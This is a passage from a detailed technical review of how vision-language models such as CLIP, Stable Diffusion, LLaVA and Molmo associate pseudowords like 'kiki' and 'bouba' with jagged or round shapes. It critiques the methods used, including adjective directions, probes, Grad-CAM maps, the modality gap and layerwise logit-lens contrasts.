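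The two smaller encoders serve as a negative control. They received the same pseudowords and adjectives, and their AUCs were close to 0.5, so the method does not automatically produce a positive result. MiniLM ranked "kiki" 60 points above "bouba", more than CLIP did, but barely separated the full set, which is another reason not to rely on the famous pair alone. The supplement lists MPNet at 109 million parameters, DistilRoBERTa at 82 million, MiniLM at 33 million and ALBERT at 2 million, so size may matter, but the models also differ in other ways.

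Alper and Averbuch-Elor call these results mixed. The phonetic score is the main reason to think that images contribute something, since MPNet's phonetic AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for CLIP. MPNet's rankings of real words also followed spelling more obviously, with "baboon", "mongoose", "moo" and "hobo" at the round end. Training on captioned images may have made CLIP's pseudoword direction reflect shape more and letters less.

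The phonetic AUC was computed from only 20 adjectives, which form 100 pairs of one jagged and one round adjective. CLIP ordered 98 of those pairs correctly and MPNet ordered 82. With so few adjectives, the standard error of MPNet's figure is about 0.10, so another list could narrow the gap considerably. CLIP's text encoder is also about three times the size of MPNet and was trained on different text. A fairer control would be CLIP's own text encoder trained on the same captions without the images.

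In *Adversarially Probing Cross-Family Sound Symbolism in 27 Languages*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected 30 adjectives from each language and trained simple classifiers to predict size from the sounds in each word. The classifiers did better than chance across unrelated languages, even after the researchers suppressed information that identified the language. Real vocabularies therefore also contain a link between form and size that a model could learn from text. This result does not show whether they contain an equally useful link between form and shape.

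Kowalczyk's (2026) thesis, *Magnitude symbolism without sound*, tested whether models apply such a link to new words. Three models rated how large a jewel would be if a speaker of an unknown language described it with words such as "ibib". DeepSeek-V3.1, the only text-only model, gave higher ratings to words with voiced consonants such as "b" than to words with voiceless ones such as "p", as people tend to do. GPT-4o mini, which also processes images, followed the human pattern more closely than DeepSeek-V3.1 did, but Qwen3.5-9B, also multimodal, partly reversed it. A model can therefore show some size symbolism without training on images, and training on images does not guarantee the human pattern.

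The evidence for DeepSeek is fairly weak. The effect of voicing was reliable when Kowalczyk pooled ordinary spelling with two kinds of phonetic transcription, but the analysis counted the three versions of each word as independent. Ordinary spelling alone produced no reliable effect. Kowalczyk interprets the stronger results for transcription as a sign that the models respond to phonetic features and do not rely on memory. The results could equally mean that the models memorized a rule, because linguistics articles about sound symbolism often write their examples in phonetic transcription.

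### From the text encoder to generated pictures

To include images in the measurement, Alper and Averbuch-Elor used Stable Diffusion to generate 50 pictures for each pseudoword. They ran the pictures through CLIP's image encoder, averaged the embeddings and scored this average against the same adjective direction *g*. The geometric AUC was 0.74 and the phonetic AUC was 0.97.

This result is stronger evidence of a link to shape than CLIP's 0.77, because the pseudoword can affect the score only through a picture. The picture also retains little of the spelling. With Stable Diffusion, "diamond" had a phonetic score near the jagged end of the nouns, although it has five round-type letters and one jagged-type letter. "Turnip" scored near the round end despite having more jagged-type letters than round-type ones.

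The pictures could still result from associations between words. If Stable Diffusion's text encoder places "kitaki" near "spiky", the generator may draw something spiky for that reason alone. The adjective direction also covers qualities other than outline. The adjective lists include "fat", "soft" and "hard", and the adjectives at the round end of Stable Diffusion's ranking include "obese", "pregnant", "stinky" and "drowsy".

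The supplement reports lower geometric AUCs, between 0.59 and 0.63, for three other image generators. These figures come from one picture per pseudoword instead of 50, so random variation between pictures probably lowered them. The weaker effect in GALIP, the generator trained on different captions, may therefore be weak evidence about the influence of its training data.

All of these measurements use CLIP to judge the results, so the human study is an important check. Participants saw two generated pictures and decided which pseudoword went with which. One hundred people judged pictures generated from "kiki" and "bouba", and 73% of their answers were correct. Another 75 judged pictures from other jagged-type and round-type pseudowords, and 55% were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similar, at 70% and 56%, for participants who had not heard of the effect.

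Alper and Averbuch-Elor also report overall success rates of 89% and 78%, estimated with a regression that has a separate term for each question. The raw percentages are easier to interpret, because the intercept of such a regression can describe one reference question instead of the average question. The general effect is small, at 55%. This result also depends on 40 pairs of pictures, each the most typical of its batch of 50, and might be somewhat higher or lower with different pseudowords.

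A second check avoids both CLIP and human judges. A standard corner-detection algorithm found an average of 12.75 corners in pictures from jagged-type pseudowords and 11.47 in pictures from round-type ones. With 16,200 pictures in each class, the difference has a *t*-statistic of 12.028, but much of that comes from the number of pictures. The standardised effect size is

*d* = 12.028 × √(1/16,200 + 1/16,200) ≈ 0.13.

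The averages therefore differ by about 13% of a standard deviation. If the counts were normally distributed, a random jagged-type picture would have more corners than a random round-type one about 54% of the time.

The test also treats the 50 pictures of each pseudoword as independent, which they are not. If "donudo" leads Stable Diffusion to draw doughnuts, most of its 50 pictures will have few corners for the same reason. When pictures of the same word have a correlation of *r*, the *t*-statistic shrinks by a factor of √(1 + 49*r*). It falls to about 5.0 if *r* is 0.1 and to 2.4 if *r* is 0.5. Words that share syllables reduce it further. Averaging each word's pictures before comparing words, with a term for each syllable, would give a more reliable test. The algorithm also counts corners in the background as well as those of the object.

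### Whether adjectives give the right direction

*Investigating Iconicity in Vision-and-Language Models* (Iida and Funakura, 2024) used the same method in a replication with Japanese versions of CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The geometric AUC was only 0.43 for CLIP and 0.51 for Stable Diffusion.

Iida and Funakura suggest that the models learned associations specific to Japanese. Besides associating /p/ with roundness, the models placed /g/ closer to the sharp end and /s/ closer to the round end. This fits Japanese words such as "giza-giza" for "serrated" and "sube-sube" for "smooth". The explanation is plausible, but Iida and Funakura arrived at it after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new words with the predictions fixed in advance.

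Their second explanation is that the method itself may be unreliable. In Japanese, the sum of the round adjectives and the sum of the jagged ones pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity for the English lists was 0.93. If the two sums are rescaled to length 1, the difference between them has a length of only 0.20 in Japanese and 0.37 in English. A small difference can still be a good measure, because the adjectives share a prompt and the subtraction is meant to remove what they share. But the smaller it is, the more easily accidental differences between the adjectives can dominate it.

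Another problem is that the Japanese lists contain ten round adjectives but only eight jagged ones. Unless the code rescales the sums, subtracting one from the other leaves two adjectives' worth of the component that all the embeddings share. If the length of each sum is proportional to its number of adjectives, this leftover makes up about 55% of the squared length of the resulting direction. The geometric score would then largely measure how typical a pseudoword's embedding is. With lists of equal length, the average differences behind the geometric and phonetic scores would have the same sign, so the unequal lists could also explain why the Japanese CLIP scored below chance on the geometric score but 0.69 on the phonetic score.

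These doubts also apply to the order of the consonants. If the direction does not represent shape, the positions of /g/ and /s/ along it are not evidence of Japanese sound symbolism. The Japanese CLIP was also much smaller than the English one, so the replication changed both model size and language.

A positive control would help decide between these explanations. The researcher leaves out one adjective, builds the direction from equal numbers of the remaining adjectives for each shape, and checks whether the omitted adjective falls on the correct side. The researcher then repeats this for every adjective. If the control fails, the direction does not distinguish shapes even in real words, so a null result for pseudowords would be uninformative. If it succeeds, the researcher can remove the direction from the model's activations to test whether the model uses it.

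Another solution is to build the direction from images, by replacing *g* with the embedding of a jagged drawing minus that of its round partner, without rescaling. The difference between the scores of "kiki" and "bouba" is then exactly the interaction contrast. The adjectives are a substitute for the drawings, and how well they work depends on how closely *g* lines up with the difference between the image embeddings.

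## Examining the image encoder and attention maps

A model can match "kitaki" to jagged drawings only if its image encoder represents jagged and round drawings differently. If a jagged drawing and its round partner had nearly identical embeddings, the interaction contrast would be close to zero for every pair of words, and that null result would not be evidence about word forms.

### Whether the encoder separates round from jagged

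The tests with real adjectives largely answer this question for CLIP's final embedding, because neither version could have matched the adjectives to the drawings if the embeddings carried no information about roundness. A probe can also show where in the encoder the difference arises and which visual property it depends on.

The drawings made from random points suit this purpose because the two members of a pair share their layout. A researcher passes each pair through the encoder and records *h*, the activations at one layer averaged over all the patches. The probe is the average difference over the training pairs,

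*d* = average of [*h*(jagged) − *h*(round)].

For a new pair, the probe is correct if *d* · [*h*(jagged) − *h*(round)] is positive, and random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The subtraction mostly cancels the effects of position and size. The researcher then repeats this at every layer.

The 17 existing pairs are too few to evaluate a probe reliably. A probe that got 12 of them right would be 71% accurate, but guessing does at least that well about 7% of the time, and testing a dozen layers makes it more likely that at least one will reach that accuracy by chance. The program can easily generate hundreds of pairs.

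High accuracy could still come from something other than the outline, such as the amount of ink, since the curves and straight lines differ in length. Running the same probe on the raw pixels, and on a copy of the encoder with random weights, shows how much accuracy is possible without a trained encoder. The control tasks described for text probes also help here. Cutting each picture into small squares and shuffling them preserves corners inside the squares but destroys the overall outline, so a probe that still succeeds must be using local detail.

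Line drawings also have no texture, so success with them does not show what the encoder relies on in ordinary pictures. Networks trained on photographs can often recognise an object from its surface, such as fur, while making little use of its outline. Texture is easier to recognise from a small area. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers on single-patch embeddings from DINOv2, a large Vision Transformer that learned from images without captions. The classifiers identified the texture from one ordinary patch in 63.1% of pictures in a texture collection, but the car model in only 10.8% of pictures in a car collection. The comparison is rough because the two collections have different numbers of classes.

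The distinction between outline and surface could explain part of the disagreement about CLIP. Several adjectives on Alper and Averbuch-Elor's lists, such as "soft", "plush" and "prickly", describe surfaces at least as much as outlines, and Stable Diffusion's pictures show surface texture. A model that linked "bodubo" to softness would give a positive result with those pictures and a null result with line drawings. None of the VLM studies described so far separates the two properties. Researchers could separate them with pictures in which outline and surface conflict, such as a spiky shape with a furry surface and a round shape covered in gravel.

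### Why a t-SNE plot is weak evidence

The published evidence about CLIP's image embeddings comes from t-SNE, a method that plots each embedding as a point in two dimensions and keeps close neighbours close. In the plots by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, curved and jagged drawings form separate groups for both versions of CLIP, even though some pairs of drawings differ only in how their points are joined. The words also form separate groups in a plot of the text embeddings. The researchers conclude that each encoder can distinguish its own inputs and that the difficulty is in combining the two.

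Shahrasbi plotted the same images and found that they also group by background, with white shapes on black separate from black shapes on white. Köhler's original pair and some other older drawings overlap in the plot. The most famous images in the literature may therefore be among the harder ones for CLIP, so a null result for them alone would be less informative than one for the generated pairs.

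A t-SNE plot distorts the distances between groups, and its layout changes with the settings and random starting point. With 34 images, a reader can often find a line that separates two colours of dots, but there are no new images to test it on. Overlap between the colours is also weak evidence that the groups are mixed in CLIP's embeddings, because a two-dimensional plot cannot preserve every difference across 512 or 1,024 dimensions. A probe tested on new pairs avoids these problems.

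Even perfect separation on both sides says little about whether the two sides fit together. For a pair of words and a pair of drawings, the interaction contrast in CLIP is

*D* = ‖*u*(bouba) − *u*(kiki)‖ × ‖*v*(round) − *v*(jagged)‖ × cos θ,

where *u* and *v* are sentence and image embeddings rescaled to length 1 and θ is the angle between the two differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sentences have a similarity of 0.92 and the drawings 0.96. The differences then have lengths of 0.40 and 0.28, so *D* can be anything from −0.11 to 0.11. Both encoders separate their inputs equally well in all these cases. If the two differences are at right angles, *D* is zero, which is what Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect. But a *D* of 0.02, like the one in the earlier example, needs a cosine of only 0.18, and no t-SNE plot could reveal an alignment that slight.

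### How Grad-CAM produces a map

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also wanted to know whether CLIP uses the relevant parts of a picture, and for this they turned to Grad-CAM. The method starts from a score and works back to a layer that still has a spatial layout. For the ResNet version, the steps are:

1. Compute *s*, the cosine similarity between the sentence and the picture.
2. Take the last layer of filters. It outputs a grid of activations for each feature *k*, written *A*ₖ(*x*, *y*), where *x* and *y* give the position.
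3. Compute the gradient of *s* with respect to each activation, which is how fast the score would change if that activation changed slightly.
4. Average the gradients for each feature over all positions. This gives αₖ, the feature's weight for this sentence.
5. Add up the weighted features at each position and replace negative totals with zero:

*M*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ(*x*, *y*)).

6. Enlarge the result to the size of the picture and display it as a heatmap.

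A Vision Transformer has no such filters in its later layers, so Shahrasbi's version uses the attention weights in the last attention layer. It combines these weights with their gradients, averages over the layer's parallel attention units and again removes negative values.

CLIP's image encoder processes the picture without the sentence, so its activations and attention weights are the same for "bouba", "kiki" and "spiky". Only the gradients used in these maps depend on the word. The maps are often described as showing where the model "looks" when given a word, which is therefore misleading for CLIP. Two sentences that differ in a single invented name also have similar embeddings, so their gradients and maps will tend to be similar.

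Computing the map from the difference *s*(bouba) − *s*(kiki), instead of from *s*(bouba) alone, would help. Whatever raises both scores equally would then drop out of the gradients, and the map would show only which regions raise one score more than the other.

### The side-by-side experiment

Kouwenhoven and colleagues placed the two shapes from each of the 17 image pairs side by side in one picture. They made a Grad-CAM map for each word, summed the importance in each half, and treated the half with the larger sum as the model's choice. The expected shape was on the left in eight or nine of the pictures and on the right in the rest. The design imitates the cross-cultural study by Ćwiek and colleagues.

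The direct comparison with people used the two classic word pairs, bouba-kiki and maluma-takete, with all ten prompts. Under the both-correct rule, neither version of CLIP scored reliably above the 25% line, and both scored far below the English-speaking participants in the cross-cultural study.

They then tested the larger sets of words, scoring round-type and jagged-type words separately. With the ResNet version, the maps tended to give the round shape more importance for every type of word, including real adjectives such as "spiky". With the ViT version, the maps favoured the expected shape for real adjectives but were at chance for pseudowords.

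When the two shapes swapped places, the maps still favoured the same shape in 77.0% of cases for the ResNet version and 73.5% for the ViT version. These figures measure stability, not association, since a map that favoured the round shape for every word would score 100%. Stability was about the same for real adjectives as for pseudowords. In the remaining quarter or so of cases, the position of the shapes determined the result, and Shahrasbi reports that 77% of these cases favoured the left half. Balancing the positions does not recover these trials, because if the map favours the left half for both "bouba" and "kiki", one of the two answers must be wrong.

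Shahrasbi's master's thesis used the same method with a single prompt and obtained different results for pseudowords. The percentages below, calculated from the log-odds in the thesis, are the share of maps in which the expected half received more importance. They are averaged over both types of word, so a general preference for round shapes cancels out.

| Words | ViT | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real adjectives | 65% | 53% (not reliably above 50%) |
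| Alper and Averbuch-Elor's pseudowords | 52% | 54% |
| Two-syllable words from Nielsen and Rendall's syllables | 47% | 42% |

The thesis counts the middle row as a success for both versions, but the effect is small and the statistics overstate its reliability. For each version, the test treats about 22,000 maps as independent, although they come from only 36 syllables and 17 pairs of images. The last row is harder to explain because its maps favour the unexpected shape. If the maps reflected a general link between letter patterns and shapes, the two sets of pseudowords should have shifted them in the same direction. Some other difference between the sets, such as how their words split into tokens, may be responsible.

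### When the map misses a known association

The result for real adjectives matters most for judging the method. The ResNet version matched adjectives to single images well, but its side-by-side maps show little or no sign that it tells "spiky" from "smooth". Because the maps missed an association that the model is known to have, their failure to detect one for pseudowords is not evidence that it is absent. Each shape in the side-by-side pictures is also smaller than in the single ones and has a neighbour, which is another reason to doubt the test.

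The ViT version passes this check, so its null result deserves more weight. But the maps are not very sensitive. In Shahrasbi's data, real adjectives moved the result from 50% to 65%. If the effect on the maps is proportional to the strength of the association, an association one fifth as strong would move it to 53%, close to the 52% for Alper and Averbuch-Elor's words.

Recording only which half of the image has more importance loses more information. If the round half has 60% of the importance for "bouba" and 56% for "kiki", it has the larger share both times, so the pair counts as a failure even though the share shifted in the expected direction. Reporting the difference between the two shares would keep this information, for the same reason that the interaction contrast is better than a count of top choices.

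Removing negative values can even reverse a result. Suppose that for "bouba" the round half has only positive contributions, which add up to 5, while the jagged half has positive contributions of 6 and negative ones of −4. The round half has the larger total, 5 against 2, but without the negative values the jagged half has the larger total, 6 against 5. Shahrasbi calls this a limitation and suggests also analysing the regions that lower the score.

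Shahrasbi tried six ways of summarising a map, including the single brightest point, and chose the sum partly because it performed better and gave more stable results. Like Kras's choice of prompt, this favours a positive result. Choosing the measure with real adjectives would avoid the problem.

Several standard checks can show whether a saliency map, the general name for heatmaps of this kind, depends on what the model has learned:

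- Replace the model's weights with random values, starting from the last layer, and make the map again. If it barely changes, it mostly reflects the picture. Some saliency methods fail this test because they largely trace edges.
- Use an unrelated word, such as "Tuesday". A map that resembles the one for "kiki" is not about "kiki".
- Put two familiar objects side by side, such as a cat and a dog, at the size of the test shapes, and see whether the map for "cat" favours the cat.
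- Cover the brightest region and measure the similarity again. If it hardly falls, the region was not important.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues' adjectives serve the same purpose as the cat and the dog. Neither they nor Shahrasbi reports the other three checks. The last of these is the most direct because it measures the change in the score rather than inferring it from gradients.

### Whether the map has to fall on the edges

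Besides adding up the importance in each half, Kouwenhoven and colleagues inspected a small sample of maps. The bright areas were mostly at the centres of the shapes or in the background, rather than on spikes or curves. They count this as further evidence against an association, because they think a bouba-kiki effect requires attention to such features.

This argument fits poorly with their reason for summing over a whole half, which is that people perceive objects as wholes. If the shape as a whole matters, the map doesn't have to pick out its edges.

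The maps are also too coarse to distinguish edges from centres reliably. Shahrasbi's pictures are 224 pixels wide, and the ViT version cuts them into a 7 by 7 grid of 32-pixel patches. The last layer of filters in the ResNet version has a grid of the same size. Each shape, with its margins, covers about 3.5 by 3.5 patches, so a spike and the space beside it will often share a patch. The smooth heatmap is only an enlargement of the grid's 49 values. The line between the two shapes also runs through the middle of the fourth column, so the importance of those patches cannot be assigned to either shape alone.

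A more basic problem is that an activation's position does not determine what information it carries. By the last layer of a Vision Transformer, attention has repeatedly mixed information between patches, so a patch at the centre of a shape may represent the curvature of the whole outline. Similarly, the last token of "kitaki" can represent the whole word.

The background is an even clearer case. Darcet and colleagues found that about 2% of the patches in DINOv2 end up with embeddings roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches mostly lie in uniform areas where neighbouring patches look alike. Simple classifiers could recover less local information from them than from ordinary patches. They located the patch correctly 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for ordinary patches, and reconstructed its pixels less accurately. But they could recover far more about the picture as a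 whole:

| Trained on the embedding of | Aircraft model | Car model | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary patch | 17.1% | 10.8% | 63.1% |
| One unusually long patch | 79.1% | 85.2% | 84.9% |

Darcet and colleagues infer that large models learn to recognise patches that contain little information and reuse them to store information about the whole image. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite this work to explain the bright background areas, and say that such patches are used for computation and do not describe visual information. The table suggests that these patches do carry visual information, so a bright patch in an empty corner could hold the kind of global shape information that the association needs.

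Such patches would also distort the sums. In a grid of 49 patches, 2% is about one patch, and one very bright patch could determine which half has the larger sum. In Shahrasbi's pictures, two squares side by side fill only half of a square canvas, and the rest is plain background where such a patch could appear.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the CLIP models in the experiment. Darcet and colleagues took these measurements on the largest version of DINOv2, although they also saw the unusual patches in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Among the DINOv2 models, only the three largest had them, which might suggest that a small CLIP model would not. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on more models and found that a small OpenCLIP model had at least as many of these patches as a much larger one.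 They also found bright spots in attention maps where the embedding was of normal length, so a bright background patch in a Grad-CAM map may not store global information.

A researcher can test this by measuring the lengths of a model's patch embeddings and training the round-jagged probe on the bright patches alone. If the probe succeeds there, the map is consistent with a shape feature. If it fails there but succeeds on patches along the outline, the argument from the maps is much stronger.

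Another option is to remove the unusual patches and make the maps again. Darcet and colleagues did this by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, where the model can store global information instead. This removed the long embeddings from all three types of model they trained, but it requires training a new model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a method for existing models, which edits the activations of the neurons that create the long embeddings. Cleaner maps do not necessarily locate objects better, though. Darcet and colleagues also tested a method that finds objects using a model's internal features. On one set of photographs, registers improved its score from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 but lowered it from 38.8% to 37.1% for OpenCLIP.

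### Pointing and masks in Molmo

The third experiment in Kras's master's thesis tested where Molmo points when asked, although the thesis describes it as an analysis of attention patterns. Molmo answered each request with a pair of coordinates. Kras gave the point to SAM 2, a separate model that outlines the object at a given location, and laid the resulting mask over the picture. The mask shows what SAM 2 treats as one object around the point. It does not show which patches influenced Molmo's answer, so the experiment did not measure attention.

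The 72 choices were too few to distinguish a moderate association from none. Kras also counted one trial as correct even though the mask lay outside the shape. Pointing still has an advantage over Grad-CAM, because the model chooses between the shapes directly and researchers don't have to infer its choice from a heatmap.

Kras left Llama 3.2 out of this experiment, citing a lack of resources and of built-in support for locating things in images. The two theses and the study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore do not measure image attention in Llama or Molmo.

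### What the image side can decide

Evidence from the image encoder is most useful when it is negative. If a well-designed probe could not separate round from jagged drawings in the final embedding, and the model also failed to match real adjectives to the drawings, a null result for pseudowords would be due to the images or the encoder, and better words or prompts would not help.

A researcher could also test the letter-shape explanation by showing the image encoder pictures of single printed letters in many fonts and measuring where they fall along the round-jagged direction obtained from the drawings. If "o" and "k" fell in the same place, the encoder would have no basis for connecting the look of the letters with the look of the shapes, but if they fell on opposite sides, the explanation would remain possible.

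CLIP's image encoder gives a drawing the same embedding whichever word accompanies it, so measuring the encoder alone cannot determine why "kitaki" and "bodubo" score differently. The image encoders in Molmo and LLaVA work the same way, so in those models the difference in scores has to arise later, inside the language model.

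## Examining the layers where word and image meet

In CLIP, word and image meet only once, when the model compares two finished embeddings. With *u* and *v* again standing for the sentence and image embeddings rescaled to length 1, the score *s*(*i*, *w*) is *u*(*w*) · *v*(*i*), and the interaction contrast becomes

*D* = [*u*(bouba) · *v*(round) − *u*(kiki) · *v*(round)] − [*u*(bouba) · *v*(jagged) − *u*(kiki) · *v*(jagged)].

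Both terms in the first bracket contain *v*(round), and both terms in the second contain *v*(jagged). Factoring them out gives

*D* = [*u*(bouba) − *u*(kiki)] · [*v*(round) − *v*(jagged)].

CLIP therefore associates the words with the shapes to the extent that the vector from "kiki" to "bouba" points in the same direction as the vector from the jagged drawing to the round one.

### Two good encoders with no association

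An example with invented embeddings of only two numbers shows how both encoders can separate their classes while *D* is zero:

| Input | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| bouba | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| kiki | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Round drawing | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Jagged drawing | −0.6 | 0.8 |

The second number perfectly separates the words, and the first does the same for the drawings. But the difference between the words is (0, 1.2) and the difference between the drawings is (1.2, 0), so their dot product is zero. With the round drawing, "bouba" scores 0.96 and "kiki" scores 0. With the jagged drawing, "bouba" scores 0 and "kiki" scores −0.96. "Bouba" scores 0.96 higher than "kiki" with both drawings, which is a pure lexical bias.

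CLIP has a similar problem with colours. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, it often cannot tell the correct caption from one with the colours swapped. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, measured an accuracy of 0.56 on simple computer-generated scenes, where guessing gives 0.50. They also trained linear probes to name the colour of a particular object, and these reached 0.96 from the image embedding and 1.00 from the text embedding. The same probes reached 0.66 and 0.85 on encoders trained to register which colours were present without linking them to objects, which makes these controls a better baseline than the 0.12 expected from guessing among the eight colours. CLIP did better than the controls, so each of its embeddings contains the link between colour and object, but the comparison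 between the embeddings fails to use it.

Koishigarina and colleagues improved the matching by applying a learned linear transformation to the text embeddings. That makes sense for colours, because a caption is either right or wrong, but it would prove little for pseudowords, because a transformation fitted to produce the bouba-kiki effect could produce the reverse effect just as easily. In the two-number example, rotating the word embeddings a quarter turn clockwise changes *D* to 1.44, and rotating them anticlockwise changes it to −1.44. Fitting the transformation on real adjectives and then testing it on pseudowords would avoid this circularity, though a positive result could still be text-mediated.

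### The modality gap

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space, which is called the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports that the size of this gap hardly depends on the number of embedding dimensions. In four models with between 64 and 512 dimensions, the gap was between 0.33 and 0.36.

The cause of the modality gap is still uncertain. One explanation is that each encoder maps its inputs into its own narrow cone even before training, and training never brings the two cones together. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that removed this and other suspected causes but still ended with a gap, and attributes the gap to the training objective CLIP uses. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the competing accounts and concludes that there is still no mechanistic explanation.

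The interaction contrast does not depend on which account is right. Split each embedding into the average for its modality and a remainder, so that *u*(*w*) = *ū* + *u*′(*w*) and *v*(*i*) = *v̄* + *v*′(*i*). The gap is the difference between *ū* and *v̄*. The score is then

*s*(*i*, *w*) = *ū* · *v̄* + *ū* · *v*′(*i*) + *u*′(*w*) · *v̄* + *u*′(*w*) · *v*′(*i*).

These four terms have the same form as the earlier split into a constant, an image preference, a lexical bias and a part that depends on the combination. The third term is one geometric source of lexical bias, because a word whose embedding leans towards the average image scores higher with every image. In the example, *v̄* is (0, 0.8), which accounts for the whole 0.96 advantage of "bouba". Subtracting one word from another removes *ū*, and subtracting one drawing from another removes *v̄*, so neither average affects *D*. Researchers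 who close the gap by shifting the embeddings should not then rescale them to length 1, because rescaling also changes the differences.

### Whether images and words share features

A mismatch in direction does not cancel out of *D*. If the text side represents roundness along one direction and the image side along another, *D* shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, measured such mismatches with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, with each feature ideally standing for one concept. They trained one on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then matched the features that were active for the same image-caption pairs. In CLIP, the cosine between the image and text features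 was only 0.58 for baseball and 0.50 for policeman. Matched features also pointed in different directions in three other models of the same kind. If the features for roundness in CLIP are as misaligned as those for baseball, *D* would be 58% of its value under perfect alignment. That could weaken an association but not hide it completely, and the same mismatch would affect real adjectives, which CLIP matches to the drawings fairly well.

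Training one autoencoder on both kinds of embedding seems a simpler way to look for shared features, but the autoencoder often learns separate image and text features for the same concept. Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this split gives the best reconstruction when the concept's image and text directions differ and the autoencoder has enough features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports the same split for standard autoencoders on CLIP and three related models, but finds features that respond to both images and text using a different autoencoder design. An autoencoder may therefore fail to find a shared "round" feature even if the model has one.

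Researchers have also applied the method inside models that answer questions. *Line of Sight* (2025) trains autoencoders on activations from both image and text tokens and stresses the need to balance the numbers of each. In an exploratory analysis of LLaVA 1.5, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compares the top 1% of features for an image of an object class with the top 1% for the class's name, and finds overlap for most classes examined. A similar test could find the features that respond to both round drawings and the word "round", then check whether "bodubo" activates them more than "kitaki" does. Stronger activation would fit a text-mediated association, but a direct link between letter patterns and shapes might use the same features.

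### Four places to read in a language model

Word and image meet at more than one point in LLaVA and Molmo. A researcher can take measurements at the connector, the image tokens, the last token of the pseudoword and the final token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

The probe used on the image encoder can also test whether the difference between round and jagged drawings survives the connector's conversion into the language model's format. Comparing the connector's output with the input embedding of the word "round" would be less reliable. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found in *LatentLens* that image tokens entering the language model most resemble the activations of words at about layers 8 to 16, where the model has already processed each word in its context.

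The image tokens can show whether the language model represents the drawing as something like "round" or "spiky". The logit lens, a common tool for reading them, applies the model's output step to an intermediate activation to score every token in the vocabulary. Across 15 models, the logit lens gave a meaningful description for only 24% of image tokens. LatentLens, a method from Krojer and colleagues, compares each image token with stored activations of words from about three million captions, and gave one for 68%. GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions were meaningful, and its judgments agreed substantially with those of human judges. The image tokens may therefore still represent a drawing as round even when the logit lens doesn't produce "round".

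The order of the image and the question also matters. When the image comes first, as it usually does, the image tokens cannot attend to the question, so their activations are the same for "kitaki" and "bodubo". If the word comes first, it can affect those activations. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that instructions can change how a model represents an image, by marking the relevant object and strengthening relevant features. Testing both orders would show whether "kitaki" makes a model represent a drawing's spikes more strongly.

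With the image first, the last token of the pseudoword is the earliest position that can combine the whole name with the drawing. Let *h*(*i*, *w*) be the activation there at some layer. The equivalent of the interaction contrast is a vector:

[*h*(round, bouba) − *h*(round, kiki)] − [*h*(jagged, bouba) − *h*(jagged, kiki)].

This vector is zero if changing the drawing shifts the activations for both words equally. A non-zero vector is weak evidence of an association, because the layers are nonlinear, so two arbitrary drawings will rarely shift the activations for both words by exactly the same amount. A better test is to find the direction that separates matching from mismatching pairs of real adjectives and drawings, then measure how far the vector extends along it.

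### The contrast at every layer

At the answer position, a researcher can compute *D* itself. In separate runs, the prompt asks "Is this a kitaki?" or "Is this a bodubo?" about each drawing. Let *z*ₗ be the score for an answer when the logit lens reads layer *l*. Then define

*s*ₗ(*i*, *w*) = *z*ₗ(yes) − *z*ₗ(no)

and substitute *s*ₗ for *s* in the interaction contrast. "Yes" and "no" are usually single tokens, so this avoids having to sum or average scores over the tokens of the names. A general tendency to answer "yes" cancels, and so does a tendency to answer "yes" to one of the names.

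Suppose a model with 32 layers gives these invented results, where a positive preference favours "bodubo":

| Layer | Preference, round drawing | Preference, jagged drawing | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 24 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

At layer 16, the model's preference changes with the drawing. By the last layer, the lexical bias is so large that the answers barely depend on the shape. A study of the answers alone would report a null result, even though the model had computed something like the association by layer 16.

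Scores from different layers are on different scales, which might explain part of the fall from 0.6 to 0.1. Dividing each *D* by the value for real adjectives at the same layer would help. The logit lens also works less well in early layers, because their activations are less like the final-layer activations that the output step was trained on. A probe trained separately at each layer avoids that problem, but it may find information that the model never uses.

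### When the image reaches the words

*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) blocks attention between chosen positions and finds that information moves in three stages. In the lower layers, general information about the whole image moves into the question's tokens. Image information relevant to the question then moves into those tokens, and in the higher layers the combined information moves to the answer position. If models process pseudowords in the same way, an association between a pseudoword and an image should appear at the pseudoword's last token before it appears at the answer position.

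Other studies disagree about the early layers. *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (2026) masks the image tokens at different depths in seven models. Masking them in shallow layers sharply reduces accuracy, but masking them after layers 18 to 20 hardly changes it, which suggests that the text tokens already contain the necessary image information by then. *VisiPruner* (2025) finds no meaningful flow between image and text in shallow layers. It suggests that these layers identify the kind of answer required, since a question beginning "How many cars" already produces "number" at layer 10. The two findings are compatible if masking the image early also removes it from the later layers that would have used it.

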